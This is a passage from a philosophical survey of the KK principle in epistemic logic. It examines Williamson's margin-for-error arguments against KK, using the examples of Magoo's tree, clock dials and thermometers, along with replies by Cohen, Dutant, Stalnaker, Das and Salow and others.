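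Cohen (2021), in *Inexact Knowledge and Dynamic Introspection*, gives a similar example with more exact figures. Ann looks at a clock whose minute hand points to 17, and learns that the hand is between 16 and 18. Her optometrist then tells her that on this occasion she could not distinguish positions a tenth of a minute apart. Ann knows by looking that the hand is not at 15.9 or 18.1, so she can also rule out 16 and 18, which trims the interval to 16.1–17.9. She cannot trim it again. She did not rule out 16 just by looking, so what the optometrist said is consistent with the hand being at 16.1, and for all she knows it is there.

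Cohen agrees with Dokic and Égré, and with Sharon and Spectre, that the margin can be used only once, but he dislikes their use of separate operators. The students' knowledge comes entirely from testimony, so a distinction between perception and reflection cannot explain their case. Cohen admits that one could introduce one operator for Aya's testimony and another for Bob's, but he thinks this would obscure the point. Adding operators also multiplies the principles a theory has to consider. Any principle of the form "if the agent knows p in way h, then it knows in way i that it knows p in way j" is a possible version of KK, so n ways of knowing give n³ versions, and five give 125. A theorist who accepts some of these and rejects others just to stop Williamson's argument could be accused of being ad hoc.

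This count overstates the problem. Dokic and Égré's derivation uses only one of the eight principles, and Cohen must also decide when people know the source of their knowledge, even if he does not write the answer as a formula. Tarnowski raises a different objection, that operators tied to sources make it hard to represent someone who combines a premise she perceives with one she remembers. Égré's system partly answers this, because perceptual knowledge also counts as a general kind of knowledge that is closed under deduction, and one could connect memory to it in the same way.

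Cohen objects to ordinary epistemic logic too, because it describes what an agent knows without recording how the agent learned it. Someone can know that Paris is the capital of France, and know that he knows it, long after forgetting where he learned it. This objection is stronger against Williamson's single K than against the version with two operators, where KKπp does mean that Magoo knows that he knows by looking that p.

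### Before and after looking

Cohen's 2021 paper keeps a single kind of knowledge but distinguishes what Ann knows before she looks from what she knows afterwards. It uses dynamic epistemic logic, which adds an operator [e], meaning roughly "after Ann has the accurate experience that e". Let e be the proposition that the hand is at 16, 17 or 18, and let her margin be one minute. Before she looks, Ann's knowledge of her margin includes K[e](K¬p(15) → ¬p(16)). The first K stands for what she knows before looking, and the second for what she knows afterwards.

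If the hand is at 17, this experience gives her knowledge of e. If it is at 16, she learns from the same experience only that the hand is somewhere from 15 to 18, because at 16 she cannot rule out 15 by sight. Before looking, she does not know where the hand will be, so she does not know that the experience will give her knowledge of e. This violates what Cohen calls dynamic introspection, the principle that if an experience will give an agent knowledge, the agent knows this in advance. KK holds in his examples both before and after Ann looks. He therefore agrees with Williamson that inexact observation limits what people know about their own knowledge, but he thinks the limit is on their ability to foresee what they will learn.

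But even a single use of the margin can give Ann too much knowledge. The optometrist's figure of a tenth of a minute was very cautious. Suppose she instead tells Ann the full margin of one minute. Ann knows by looking that the hand is not before 16 or after 18, so she can now rule out every position except 17. She has learned exactly where the hand points from one blurry look and an expert who may never have seen the clock. The two-operator version has the same problem. In Dutant's frame, Magoo knows by looking at a 666-inch tree that it is not 664 or 668 inches tall. Using his margin once in each direction rules out 665 and 667, leaving only the true height.

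Baltag and van Benthem describe the same effect with a margin of 25 inches. An observer who has narrowed the height to between 640 and 690 inches could conclude that it was exactly 665, the middle of the range. They call this "obviously unwarranted", because the true height could be anywhere in the range. They reject Williamson's form of the margin principle.

Cohen avoids this result in his own example by noting that Ann may not know her exact margin on a particular occasion, and by giving her only a small lower bound. But the one-use rule allows an expert to tell her the exact margin. The conclusion that the hand is at 17 is true, so there is no contradiction, but it is hard to believe that she could know it this way. If she cannot, repeated use is not the only problem. One possible source of the trouble is the assumption that Ann knows exactly where her visual knowledge ends, which rests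 on KK or the bridge principle.

### Does inferred knowledge have a margin too?

Williamson holds that people are fallible in memory, testimony and inference as well as in perception, so a defender of his argument can say that inferred knowledge also needs a margin of error. On this view, each time Magoo uses one margin to infer something, his new knowledge has its own margin, which he can also use if he knows it.

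Egré considers the related objection that reflective knowledge might have a margin of error. He replies that people can move from seeing that something is so to judging "I see that it is so" by a routine that seems reliable without such a margin. But this reply concerns Magoo's knowledge of his own mind. Magoo infers that the tree is not 501 inches tall, and he could be wrong about the tree even if he were never wrong about his own mind.

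Cohen replies that even if every state of knowledge has some margin, the same margin need not apply to all of them, just as everyone's having a birthday doesn't mean that everyone has the same one. For eyesight, two cases are similar if the hand is in nearly the same position on the dial. It is much less clear what makes two cases similar for knowledge that combines looking, testimony and deduction, and Cohen sees no reason to measure that similarity in minutes. Mahtani's objection that not all inexact knowledge has a margin would weaken the rejoinder further.

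Cohen also gives a counterexample to the claim that inexactness always carries over. Ann sees that the minute hand is not at 0. An infallible oracle then tells her that it is not between 1 and 16, or between 18 and 59. Assuming that the hand can point only to whole minutes, she deduces that it is at 17. Her knowledge is exact, although it depends partly on an inexact look.

But Ann needed her eyes only to rule out 0, which is far from the true position. The oracle ruled out all the nearby positions and would have said something different if the hand had been at 16, so her conclusion could not easily have been false. In the optometrist case, however, if the hand had been at 16.05, the clock could easily have looked the same to Ann, and the optometrist could have told her the same thing. She would again have concluded that the hand was between 16.1 and 17.9, and she would have been wrong. Since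 16.05 is within her one-minute margin of the true position, safety implies that she does not know this conclusion even when the hand is at 17.

The same reasoning supports the disjunctive premise, which Sharon and Spectre thought lacked support. All of Magoo's conclusions depend on one look at the tree. If the tree could have looked the same to him had it been an inch taller, he could have made the same deductions, however many there were, and reached the same conclusion. Deduction does not improve his eyesight, so he still needs a margin of error of at least an inch to know what he infers. This argument applies to each conclusion separately, so it avoids the fallacy that Cohen describes.

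A critic could reply that Ann would have judged differently if the hand had been at 16.05, because she would no longer have thought she knew by looking that it was not at 15.9. Egré, drawing on a suggestion by Hannes Leitgeb, thinks that people's knowledge and their knowledge of that knowledge may well be linked in this way, so that they lose both at the same point, though he regards this as partly an empirical question. If he is right, Ann's inference could be safe.

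### A chain of different margins

Cohen allows that someone might construct an argument against KK from a series of different margins, one for each new state of knowledge, though he doubts that it would be as appealing as Williamson's. Whether it led to a contradiction would depend on how large the margins were. Suppose that Magoo can rule out every height up to 640 inches by looking at the 666-inch tree. The argument must then cover another 26 inches to reach a contradiction. As before, it will do so if every margin is at least some fixed positive length.

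If the margins shrink, Magoo may never rule out the true height of 666 inches. Sharon and Spectre suggest a premise on which the margin after n rounds of reflection is mⁿ inches, where m is between 0 and 1. If m is 0.9, the margins can never add up to more than 9 inches, so he cannot rule out any height above 649 inches. If m is 0.99, they can add up to almost 99 inches, and he rules out the true height on the 31st step. Margins of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of an inch and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so he would eventually reach 666 inches, after about a hundred billion steps. To protect KK, the margins must shrink fast enough that their total stays below the distance from Magoo's starting point to the true height.

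Sharon and Spectre say that Williamson must therefore show both that the margin does not decrease and that Magoo can know this, which they call "a tall order indeed". The argument from safety partly meets the first demand, because every step depends on the same look at the same tree. The second is harder to meet. An optometrist could test Magoo's eyes and tell him how far his visual knowledge falls short, but he would not learn from her tests that his deductions need a margin as well. To know that, he would have to know that knowledge requires safety, and that this applies to what he infers as well as to what he sees. Since KK is a claim about all agents, Williamson needs only one possible agent as a counterexample, but that agent must know something about the nature of knowledge as well as about his own eyesight.

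## Replies that deny the agent knows its margin

Dokic and Égré, Sharon and Spectre, and Cohen all allow that Magoo knows his eyesight has a margin of error, but they limit what he can infer from this knowledge. Other philosophers doubt that he knows the margin-for-error principle even for what he sees. Some think the principle is false, so nobody could know it. Others can accept that it is true at the tree's actual height if it fails in some case Magoo cannot rule out.

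A critic might also hold that the principle is true in every case open to Magoo, but that he does not know it. Standard frames rule this position out by definition, but Bonnay and Egré's rule for evaluating claims about knowledge allows it. Dutant objects that their view leaves Magoo knowing too little, because if his margin is an inch, he cannot know even that it is at least a tenth of an inch.

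### Margins around an estimate

Dutant, building on work by Joseph Halpern, thinks Williamson's principle measures the margin from the wrong place. He describes each case by two numbers, the height of the tree and Magoo's estimate of it, and supposes that the estimate is never off by more than an inch. If Magoo estimates 100 inches, he can rule out every height except 99, 100 and 101 inches.

Suppose the tree is 99 inches tall and Magoo estimates 100. Magoo then knows that it is not 98 inches tall, although it is only an inch taller than that. Williamson's principle rules out such knowledge, but Dutant allows it because Magoo would not have estimated 100 if the tree had been 98 inches tall.

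Dutant therefore proposes a different requirement, that if Magoo estimates that the tree is i + 1 inches tall, he does not know that it is not i inches tall. His knowledge is still inexact under this requirement, which is sometimes stricter than Williamson's. When Magoo estimates 100 inches for a 99-inch tree, Williamson's principle allows him to know that it is not 101 inches tall, but Dutant's does not.

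Knowing Dutant's requirement does not help Magoo repeat Williamson's reasoning. Suppose he knows that he knows the tree is not 98 inches tall. He can infer from the new requirement only that his estimate is not 99 inches. That conclusion is about his own state of mind and does not rule out another height, as the next step would require.

According to Dutant, under Williamson's principle Magoo has to work out his own state from the state of the tree. Suppose the tree is 99 inches tall and Magoo estimates it correctly. For all he knows, it is 100 inches tall, and if it were, he might estimate 100. So by Williamson's reasoning, for all Magoo knows, his estimate is 100. But Magoo may be well aware that his estimate is 99.

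Dutant does not conclude that KK is true, since Magoo may be unsure of his own estimate. If Magoo estimates 100 inches but cannot tell whether he is estimating 99 or 100, then for all he knows his estimate is 99, in which case he could not rule out 98. He would know that the tree is not 98 inches tall without knowing that he knows it. KK holds in Halpern's frames because agents in them are never wrong or unsure about their estimates.

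Baltag and van Benthem also reject Williamson's principle, but they keep a weaker one that they find incontrovertible. Under this weaker principle, an agent with a margin of 25 inches cannot tell apart two heights within 25 inches of each other by comparing them directly. An agent looking at a 666-inch tree could still know that it is not 691 inches tall. For example, if Magoo's best guess is 665 inches, the resulting range of 640 to 690 excludes 691.

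Baltag and van Benthem's Magoo knows exactly how large his margin is, but the known-margin premise is false of him. He knows how well he can compare heights and how far a guess can be from the truth. The premise instead requires him to know how far the truth must be from any height that he knows to be wrong.

### Stalnaker's extreme case

In Andrew Bacon's reconstruction of Robert Stalnaker's objection, Magoo cannot rule out an extreme case in which the margin principle fails, given what he knows about how his best guess relates to the tree's height. He may think the case very improbable, but since he cannot rule it out, he does not know the principle.

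Baltag and van Benthem's example shows how this could work. Magoo's best guess is 665 inches, and he knows that his guesses are never wrong by more than 25. He therefore knows that the tree is not 639 inches tall, but for all he knows it is exactly 640. If it is, he has ruled out a height one inch below the true one, and the margin principle is false. The principle is true at every other height in his range.

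Magoo may have good reason to think that the tree is not 640 inches tall. Suppose that small errors are more likely than large ones, and that he gives a weight of 26 to having guessed exactly right, 25 to each error of one inch, and so on down to 1 for each error of 25 inches. The weights add up to 676, and a height of 640 inches would mean an error of 25 inches, so its probability is 1 in 676. Magoo can be almost certain that the margin principle is true. But Williamson, given his view of lottery tickets, cannot say that Magoo knows the principle just because it is so probable.

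This case has the same structure as the frame in which Magoo could place the height only between 600 and 700 inches. But it does not require strange eyesight, because he sees a 640-inch tree no more sharply than any other. He has overestimated its height by as much as he ever does. If he had guessed its height correctly, his range would have run from 615 to 665 inches.

Stalnaker's objection also explains how Magoo could fail to know a margin of even a millionth of an inch. He fails to know it if he cannot rule out that the true height is within a millionth of an inch of the end of his range, even if he does not suspect that his eyes can detect so small a difference.

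The objection protects KK only if Magoo knows exactly what his best guess is. If he knew it only roughly, he would also be unsure where his range ended, and KK could fail in the way Dutant describes. The objection also requires Magoo to keep his knowledge in the extreme case, where he overestimates the tree by 25 inches. If that error kept him from knowing that the tree was at least 640 inches tall, the case would not be a counterexample to the margin principle.

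Stalnaker and Daniel Greco both have theories of knowledge that support these assumptions. As Williamson describes them in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, looking at a clock puts an observer in a state that carries information about the hand. The state carries the information that the hand is in a certain region if the hand is always there when someone is in that state and conditions are normal. The observer is then in a position to know that the hand is in that region, even if it is at the very edge. In Williamson's formal version of these theories, the margin principle therefore fails in some normal cases, and an observer who cannot rule those cases out does not know the principle.

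Williamson objects that these theories give the observer an unexplained ability to know exactly what state it is in. A person's total bodily state carries exact information about their blood pressure, but they still have to measure it. Someone with a perfectly accurate image of a clock in their brain would not know the time until they had somehow read the image. He also doubts that what is normal must be normally normal, which the derivation of KK requires. Shortly after women gained the vote, it was normal for them to vote, but it was not yet normal for this to be normal.

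The demand for self-knowledge may be easier to meet for Magoo's guess. He can say "665" aloud, and then he knows his guess much more precisely than he knows the height of the tree. But his visual impression may contain more information than that number, and it is harder to know exactly what the impression is like.

### Accepting the margin and defending KK

Some defenders of KK don't dispute that Magoo's eyesight has a margin of error. Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, imagine him in a contest to judge the heights of trees. Whatever he judges, he could easily have made the same judgement about a tree up to 5 inches shorter. He can therefore know at most that a 100-inch tree is at least 95 inches tall, and that a 98-inch tree is at least 93.

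Looking at the 100-inch tree, Magoo correctly believes that he knows it is at least 95 inches tall. But he could easily have wrongly believed that he knew this about a 98-inch tree, so his belief that he knows seems unsafe. Das and Salow reply that he would then have formed the belief on a different basis. He actually infers that he knows from something he does know, whereas with the 98-inch tree he would have inferred it from a mere belief. An inference from "p" to "I know that p" can never lead to a false conclusion if the person knows that p.

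They defend this way of distinguishing bases with an example about deduction. A woman sees a sheep in a field and infers that there is a sheep or a cow there. The sheep nearly escaped just before she looked, and if it had, someone would have kept her from looking and falsely told her that a sheep was there. She would then have drawn the same conclusion from a false belief. If her conclusion counted as having the same basis in both cases, a simple deduction from something she knew would fail to give her knowledge.

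Williamson replies that sameness of basis is transitive. If a tiny change in the position of a clock's hand never changes the basis of a belief, many tiny changes together will not change it either, even if they move the hand halfway round the dial. If every tiny change does change the basis, too few nearby errors count against the belief. He would judge a belief by whether people form similar beliefs correctly, and similarity is not transitive. That would remove Das and Salow's reason for thinking that Magoo can always know that he knows.

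Das and Salow say that their response blocks the original argument in the same way as Dokic and Égré's, so they can allow that Magoo knows the margin of error of his eyesight. But if he knows that this margin is 5 inches, he can use it once to reason from "at least 95 inches" to "at least 100", the true height, much as Ann used hers to infer the exact position of the clock's hand. Das and Salow must therefore either accept that Magoo can learn much more by inference than by looking, or join Stalnaker in denying that he knows his margin.

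Williamson lists Jeremy Goodman and Bernhard Salow among recent defenders of KK, along with Stalnaker, Greco, and Das and Salow. But in their best-known discussion of KK, *Taking a chance on KK* (2017), Goodman and Salow take no side on the premise that the agent knows its margin. They say that Williamson's margin principle is clearly in tension with KK, and explain the tension without mentioning whether the agent knows the principle. They then set margins aside to discuss a separate argument about coins and chance.

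### Cliff-edge knowledge

If the tree is exactly 640 inches tall and Magoo knows that it is at least 640, he knows a bound that is only just true. Williamson calls this cliff-edge knowledge. An agent has cliff-edge knowledge of a quantity whose true value is e if the agent knows that the value is at least e or knows that it is at most e.

The extreme case in Stalnaker's objection is a case of cliff-edge knowledge, which defenders of KK cannot easily avoid. Suppose the tree's height is a whole number of inches, and the most Magoo knows about how tall it must be is that it is at least 640 inches. Then for all he knows, it is exactly 640. By KK, he also knows that he knows it is at least 640. So for all he knows, the tree is exactly 640 inches tall and he knows that it is at least 640, which would be cliff-edge knowledge.

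Williamson thinks that normal limits on perception prevent cliff-edge knowledge in a vast range of cases, and he calls such knowledge an "epistemologically absurd" consequence of his opponents' frames. Cohen and Comesaña (2013), in *Williamson on Gettier Cases in Epistemic Logic and the Knowledge Norm*, reply that he exaggerates, though they concede that cliff-edge knowledge looks wrong in some cases. Suppose that a thermometer accurate to within 2 degrees reads 60 when the temperature is 58. If its owner knows from this that the temperature is not 57, she has gained from the thermometer's error, because a correct reading of 58 would have left 57 open. To rule this out, Brian Weatherson has proposed the principle, which Williamson endorses, that a poor measurement cannot provide knowledge about a quantity that the best possible measurement would not.

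Cohen and Comesaña then describe a thermometer to which the principle does not apply. It displays only ranges, such as 58 to 62 degrees, and does not calculate them from a more precise figure. The true temperature is always in the range, and is no more likely to be in the middle than at either end. If the temperature is 58 degrees, "58 to 62" is as good a reading as "56 to 60". They think that someone who sees "58 to 62" does know that the temperature is not 57 degrees.

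They admit that human senses probably do not work like this over most ranges. When the temperature feels like it is between 60 and 70 degrees, it is usually more likely to be 65 than 60. But they think that over some ranges the middle may be no more likely than the edges, and any such range would allow cliff-edge knowledge.

The example depends on the thermometer's error having a firm limit. If the temperature had been 57 degrees, the thermometer could not have displayed "58 to 62", so its owner could not have been misled in that way. Magoo's eyesight is unlikely to have such a limit. If he can overestimate a tree by 25 inches, he can presumably overestimate one by slightly more. When the tree is 640 inches tall and he guesses 665, a tree a fraction of an inch shorter could easily have led him to the same guess, and he would then have wrongly concluded that it was at least 640 inches tall.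 The safety condition on knowledge therefore implies that he does not know that the 640-inch tree is at least 640 inches tall. Cohen and Comesaña are not persuaded by appeals to safety, because they doubt that anyone can say which beliefs are safe without first deciding which are knowledge.

Cohen and Comesaña also argue that Williamson's alternative has its own problem. In his frames, people know less as the apparent height of a tree moves away from its real height. Suppose a tree looks and is 30 metres tall, and an observer can just barely know that it is not 13.793 metres tall. If the tree looked the same but were 29.999 metres tall, she would no longer know this. They call such knowledge "extrinsically fragile" and find it at least as counterintuitive as cliff-edge knowledge. They say a frame must allow one or the other.

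Fragility seems easier for externalists to accept than cliff-edge knowledge. They already believe that changes outside an agent can destroy its knowledge without the agent noticing, and if knowledge has a limit, a small change can take someone across it. Cliff-edge knowledge would require Magoo to be right about a boundary that his eyesight does not indicate. Such knowledge is plausible when an instrument has guaranteed limits, but much less so when someone judges trees by eye.

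### Counting heads

Everyday reasoning may seem to support the known-margin premise. In an example from Hofmann and Kohl's *No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge* (2025), a woman counts 53 people in a room of 52 and concludes that there are fewer than 100. Some philosophers think she gains this knowledge from the false premise that there are 53. Hofmann and Kohl think she relies instead on two truths, that her count came to 53 and that her margin of error for such a count is about five either way. They say she would not know the conclusion if she did not know her margin of error.

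They think she could have learned her margin from earlier counts, from general knowledge about human abilities, or from knowledge of the particular situation. None of this requires unusual introspection, and they argue that such reasoning is common in science and daily life. They also say that people's knowledge of their margins is often imprecise, which would not trouble Williamson because his argument needs only a lower bound.

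But Hofmann and Kohl's margin is a limit on how far a count can be from the truth. Suppose the woman knows that she is never wrong by more than five, and so knows that there are between 48 and 58 people in the room. If there are exactly 48, she has cliff-edge knowledge, and the margin-for-error principle is false of her. The headcount is therefore good evidence that people know how their estimates relate to the truth, which is where Stalnaker's objection begins, but not that they know the principle Williamson needs.

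Her conclusion that there are fewer than 100 people is false only if she missed at least 47 of them, so it would hardly matter if she were sometimes wrong by six or seven. Hofmann and Kohl require her to know her approximate margin, but they add that a good inference need not be deductively valid. If it is highly probable that her count was off by no more than about five, it is even more probable that there are fewer than 100 people. She does not need to know every instance of a general principle about her own knowledge.

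Williamson's argument needs Magoo to know every instance of the margin-for-error principle up to the true height. With a best guess of 665 inches, he knows that the tree is not 639 inches tall, and he is almost certain that if he knows this, it is not 640. He can therefore conclude that it is very probably not 640 inches tall. But the next step requires him to know that it is not 640, and a probability of 675 in 676 does not give him that knowledge, so the reasoning stops.

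To know the missing instance, Magoo would need a reason to think that he could not know the tree was at least 640 inches tall if it were exactly 640. He could learn how large his errors were by comparing his guesses with the heights of real trees, but not what he knew when he made the largest ones. For that he would need a philosophical argument, such as the argument from safety against cliff-edge knowledge. If that argument is sound, a better-informed Magoo could learn its conclusion, and KK would fail for him. A defender of KK who agrees that cliff-edge knowledge is impossible would have to explain why nobody like Magoo could find this out.

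## Arguments against KK that do without the premise

One can answer the argument in chapter 5 of *Knowledge and Its Limits* by denying that Magoo knows his margin of error. Chapter 4 contains another argument, which does not depend on what Magoo knows about his eyesight. Philosophers often treat the two as one argument because both use a margin-for-error principle. Tarnowski separates them, and thinks that an externalist should accept the argument in chapter 5 but can resist the one in chapter 4.

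### Luminosity

A condition is luminous if anyone in it is always in a position to know that they are in it. Being in pain and feeling cold are traditional candidates. Williamson argues in chapter 4 that only trivial conditions are luminous. If he is right, KK is false even in its weak form, the claim that knowing something is a luminous condition.

Tarnowski applies the argument to KK with a clock that has one hand and no markings. It is four o'clock, and Magoo can see from a distance that it is not six. Between four and six the hand moves through 120 steps of a minute each, all too small for Magoo to notice. The argument assumes a higher-order margin: if Magoo knows that he knows it is not six, then he would still know that it was not six if the hand were a minute further on. One round of the reasoning has three lines:

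1. With the hand at 4:00, Magoo knows that it is not six.
2. With the hand at 4:00, he knows that he knows this. This follows from line 1 by KK.
3. With the hand at 4:01, he knows that it is not six. This follows from line 2 by the higher-order margin.

Line 3 repeats line 1 with the hand one minute further on. After 120 rounds, the argument implies that when the hand is at six, Magoo knows that it is not six, which contradicts factivity.

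In the chapter 5 argument, Magoo deduces more and more about a tree of fixed height, whereas this argument keeps the proposition fixed while the hand moves. Magoo deduces nothing here, so the argument does not need closure. He also does not need to know that his eyesight has limits, only to meet KK's own conditions, such as having the concept of knowledge.

The higher-order margin also rules out the kind of frame that made KK consistent with Magoo's having a margin. In that frame, he could place the tree only between 600 and 700 inches, and there were no taller trees. Suppose we add trees from 701 to 801 inches tall, which he can place only within that range. When the tree is 700 inches tall, he knows that he knows it is not 701 inches tall. When it is 701 inches tall, he does not know that it isn't, because that is false. KK holds in the larger frame, but the higher-order margin fails where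 the two ranges meet.

### Does knowledge of one's knowledge need a margin?

The case for the higher-order margin rests on safety. Suppose that 5:40 is the last position of the hand at which Magoo knows that it is not six. KK implies that he knows that he knows this. But if the hand were at 5:41, the clock would look the same to him, and he would presumably still believe that he knew it was not six. That belief would be false, because he would not know it at 5:41. His belief at 5:40 that he knows could therefore easily have been false, so it is not safe and does not count as knowledge.

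In *The KK-Principle, Margins for Error, and Safety* (2012), Ramachandran reports that Williamson had anticipated a counterexample to KK that uses safety directly, but wanted an argument for his book that did not. This may explain why chapter 5 of the book relies on what Magoo knows about his margin.

Srinivasan (2013) writes in *Are We Luminous?* that most defenders of luminosity attack the margin premise. Williamson says that the premise follows easily from safety and the description of the example. His critics reply that it follows only on an implausible reading of safety, or with further assumptions that are just as doubtful. Ramachandran had earlier examined four ways of arguing that feeling cold is not luminous, and concluded that none works.

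Selim Berker objects in *Luminosity Regained* (2008) that Williamson's argument works only if a condition and a person's beliefs about it can be completely independent, even when the person reflects as well as anyone could. Nobody who thinks feeling cold is luminous would grant this, since they think the feeling and the belief about it are connected.

Berker's objection is much less help to a defender of KK. Whether Magoo knows that it is not six depends partly on the position of the hand and on how reliably his eyes respond to it. He could reflect perfectly on his own mind and still be wrong about either. An externalist should therefore expect mismatches between knowing and believing that one knows, even if there are none between feeling cold and believing that one feels cold.

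Ramachandran thinks one can deny a margin for second-order knowledge while keeping the "much more compelling" margin for first-order knowledge, and suggests that Dokic and Égré's distinction between perceptual and other knowledge may explain the difference. He rejects three strategies for showing that KK fails even in the most favourable circumstances, and thinks his case against the third is a positive reason to believe KK holds in those circumstances. If he is right that the two margins are independent, examples with trees and clocks support only the first-order one.

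Tarnowski similarly objects that Williamson reaches a sweeping conclusion about introspection without saying how introspection works, and that the usual examples in support of margins involve blurry vision, faded memories and vague testimony. Tarnowski proposes to restrict the margin-for-error principle to propositions that do not mention what the agent knows or believes. The higher-order margin does not follow from the restricted principle, so to refute KK one has to add that Magoo knows that principle, which is the known-margin premise again.

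He favours the restriction because it protects a different principle, that whoever believes something knows that they believe it. The luminosity argument would refute this principle as well, by assuming a margin for knowledge of one's beliefs. The argument from a known margin does not refute it, because Magoo can know that his knowledge has a margin without thinking that all his beliefs do.

Tarnowski defends this principle about belief using Alex Byrne's account of self-knowledge. According to Byrne, people find out what they believe by following a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. Someone who uses p as a premise already believes it, so anyone who tries to follow the rule ends up with a true belief about what they believe, even if p is false. This holds for a brain in a vat, whose beliefs about its surroundings are nearly all false. The corresponding rule for knowledge, "if p,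 believe that you know that p", is less reliable, because someone who falsely believes p and tries to follow it will wrongly conclude that they know p.

Tarnowski therefore thinks that people should claim knowledge only when a belief has good credentials. He believes that the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising took place in 1943 and that it will rain in three days. He is more willing to count the first belief as knowledge because he lives in Warsaw, knows the history of the war well and is good at remembering dates. Another person with this information could judge his belief as well as he can. Similarly, Magoo might see that it is not six, remember that his eyesight is poor, and decline to believe that he knows it.

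This account weakens the case for Tarnowski's restriction. If Magoo finds out whether he knows something by assessing how reliable his eyes are, he is estimating something that comes in degrees from limited evidence, and that sort of judgement needs a margin for error. Byrne's rule is a good reason to exempt "I believe that it is not six", but Tarnowski's own account gives no such reason to exempt "I know that it is not six". Tarnowski could keep his principle about belief and still accept the luminosity argument against KK.

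### Frames with a fixed margin

Another way to argue against KK is to use a frame, which describes what Magoo knows at each height, and check whether KK holds in it. In the simplest frames, the margin of error is the same at every height. If the margin is 10 inches and the tree is 666 inches tall, Magoo knows only that its height is between 656 and 676 inches. So for all he knows, the tree is 656 inches tall, and if it were, then for all he knew, it could be 646 inches tall.

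Each further "he knows that" lowers the limit, the lowest height that matters, by another 10 inches. The limit is 646 with two Ks, 636 with three, and 606 with six. Since 606 is above 600, "the tree is not 600 inches tall" is still true with six Ks in front of it. A seventh K lowers the limit to 596, so the statement with seven Ks is false. KK therefore fails for the statement with five Ks, which Magoo knows without knowing that he knows it.

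The failure can be much worse than this. In *Very Improbable Knowing*, Williamson adds probabilities to frames by treating all cases as equally likely at the start and then discarding those the agent's knowledge rules out. When the tree is 666 inches tall, 21 whole-inch heights remain open to Magoo, from 656 to 676. The strongest thing he knows is that the height is in this range, and 666 is the only height at which he would know this. At 665, for example, he could not rule out 655. So he knows that the height is in this range, although on his own evidence the probability that he knows it is only 1 in 21. One can make this probability as small as one likes by using smaller steps.

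Magoo never uses his margin as a premise in these calculations. But because the margin is the same at every height, he knows its exact size, as the clock-watcher did. Williamson concedes that the observer in his clock frames in effect knows the exact length of the interval she cannot discriminate, whereas real observers typically don't know some such features of their own powers. A defender of KK who denies that people know their margins can therefore object that the frame describes someone unlike real people.

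### Rotating the clock

In *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, Williamson asks what a whole class of more complicated frames have in common, because anyone can respond to a simple frame in which KK fails by building a more complex one in which it holds. He wants to show that KK fails because of general features of the situation, which more realistic frames should share.

The observer again looks at an unmarked dial with a single hand. A case now specifies more than the position of the hand, and two cases with the hand in the same place can differ in how well she sees. For every rotation of the dial, there is a matching rotation of cases, which turns the hand and adjusts what the observer knows to fit. The cases that one can reach from a given case by rotating it form its orbit. Williamson then imposes five constraints:

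1. Rotating a case through some angle turns the hand through the same angle.
2. If the observer cannot rule out some case in her own orbit, she cannot rule out any case in that orbit which is no further from her own.
3. Rotating two cases through the same angle does not change whether one is possible from the other.
4. In some realistic case, z, the observer can rule out at least one position of the hand.
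5. In z, there is at least one rotation, other than the one that leaves everything where it was, whose result she cannot rule out.

Under Constraint 3, the observer may be better at judging the hand's position near six and twelve than near three and nine, provided that the frame also contains a case in which the opposite is true.

Suppose that in case z the observer knows that the hand is not 90 degrees clockwise from its actual position, but cannot rule out the case that results from rotating z by 10 degrees. By constraint 3, if she were in that rotated case, she could not rule out a rotation by another 10 degrees, and the same holds at each further step. By constraint 1, nine steps move the hand 90 degrees. If the relation between cases were transitive, the ninth case would be possible from z, so she would not know that the hand was not there, contrary to the supposition. The relation is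 therefore not transitive. When the angles do not divide evenly, constraint 2 allows slightly smaller steps.

The proof also shows that KK fails in z itself, not only in some far-fetched case elsewhere in the frame. In z, the observer knows that the hand is not at the 90-degree position, but this statement is false with nine Ks in front of it. So somewhere between one K and nine, she knows something without knowing that she knows it.

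Williamson shows how little the constraints assume by combining the clock with other frames. He starts with any frame, on any subject, in which the agent knows only truths, and builds a new frame in which each case pairs a case from the old one with a position of the hand. A combined case is possible for the agent when both of its parts are. The new frame satisfies all five constraints, and KK fails in every case in it, even if the old frame obeyed KK. The constraints add no new laws to basic epistemic logic, because any formula that fails in some frame where the agent knows only truths also fails in some frame that satisfies the constraints.

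These combined frames still use a single margin for the clock, so the agent knows its size. But the constraints also allow frames in which she doesn't. As an extreme example, suppose there are two cases for each position of the hand. In the first, her eyesight is perfect, and she knows that it is perfect and exactly where the hand points. In the second, her eyesight is blurred, so she can place the hand only to within 30 degrees either way (an hour on a twelve-hour dial), and she cannot tell whether her eyesight is blurred or perfect.

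Suppose it is three o'clock and her eyesight is blurred. All five constraints hold, with this as the realistic case. She does not know that she has a margin of any size, because for all she knows her eyesight is perfect. KK still fails. She knows that it is no later than four, but for all she knows, it is half past three and her eyesight is blurred, in which case it could be half past four for all she knew. So she does not know that she knows this.

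The argument from symmetry therefore doesn't need the known-margin premise. The observer must be unable to rule out a case in which the hand has moved a little and her eyesight is no better than it actually is, but she doesn't need to know that her eyesight is this limited. If she also can't rule out cases in which she sees perfectly, she knows less about her margin, but the cases that cause KK to fail remain.

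KK can fail even if some knowledge survives any number of iterations. In a combined frame where the observer's knowledge that she is looking at a clock obeys KK, she fully knows that it is a clock. Her knowledge of the time is what Fiat calls partial, meaning that she knows something without fully knowing it. Goldstein also holds that people have both full and partial knowledge, but according to Fiat his account depends on denying the margin-for-error principle. Fiat shows that people can have both kinds of knowledge even if the principle is true.

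### Which constraint could a defender refuse?

Suppose the relation of being possible for the observer is transitive and satisfies constraints 2 and 3. Williamson also proves that, on any orbit, either every case is then possible from every other or each is possible only from itself. (A relation that never holds would also meet these conditions, but factivity excludes it.) So for KK to hold in a symmetrical frame, the observer must either learn nothing by looking or be able to rule out every rotation of her own case, however small.

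The first option violates constraint 4 and amounts to scepticism about the external world. Rejecting constraint 2 would mean, for instance, that she could rule out a rotation of 5 degrees but not one of 10. Rejecting constraint 3 would mean treating some positions of the hand as special when nothing on the dial makes them so. Williamson thinks rejecting the symmetry would be ad hoc, and he is probably right about this clock. But a defender of KK might reasonably ask how much an idealised clock shows about people's knowledge in general.

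Of the constraints, a defender of KK has most reason to reject constraint 5. Williamson calls the alternative an implausible kind of omniscience, but it does not require perfect eyesight. Suppose the observer's best estimate is three o'clock, and she knows exactly what her estimate is. Rotating her case by a few minutes moves the estimate along with the hand. She can rule out the rotated case because her estimate would be different in it, even though she cannot tell exactly where the hand is. For all she knows, the hand is at 3:05 and she still estimates three o'clock, but that case belongs to a different orbit.

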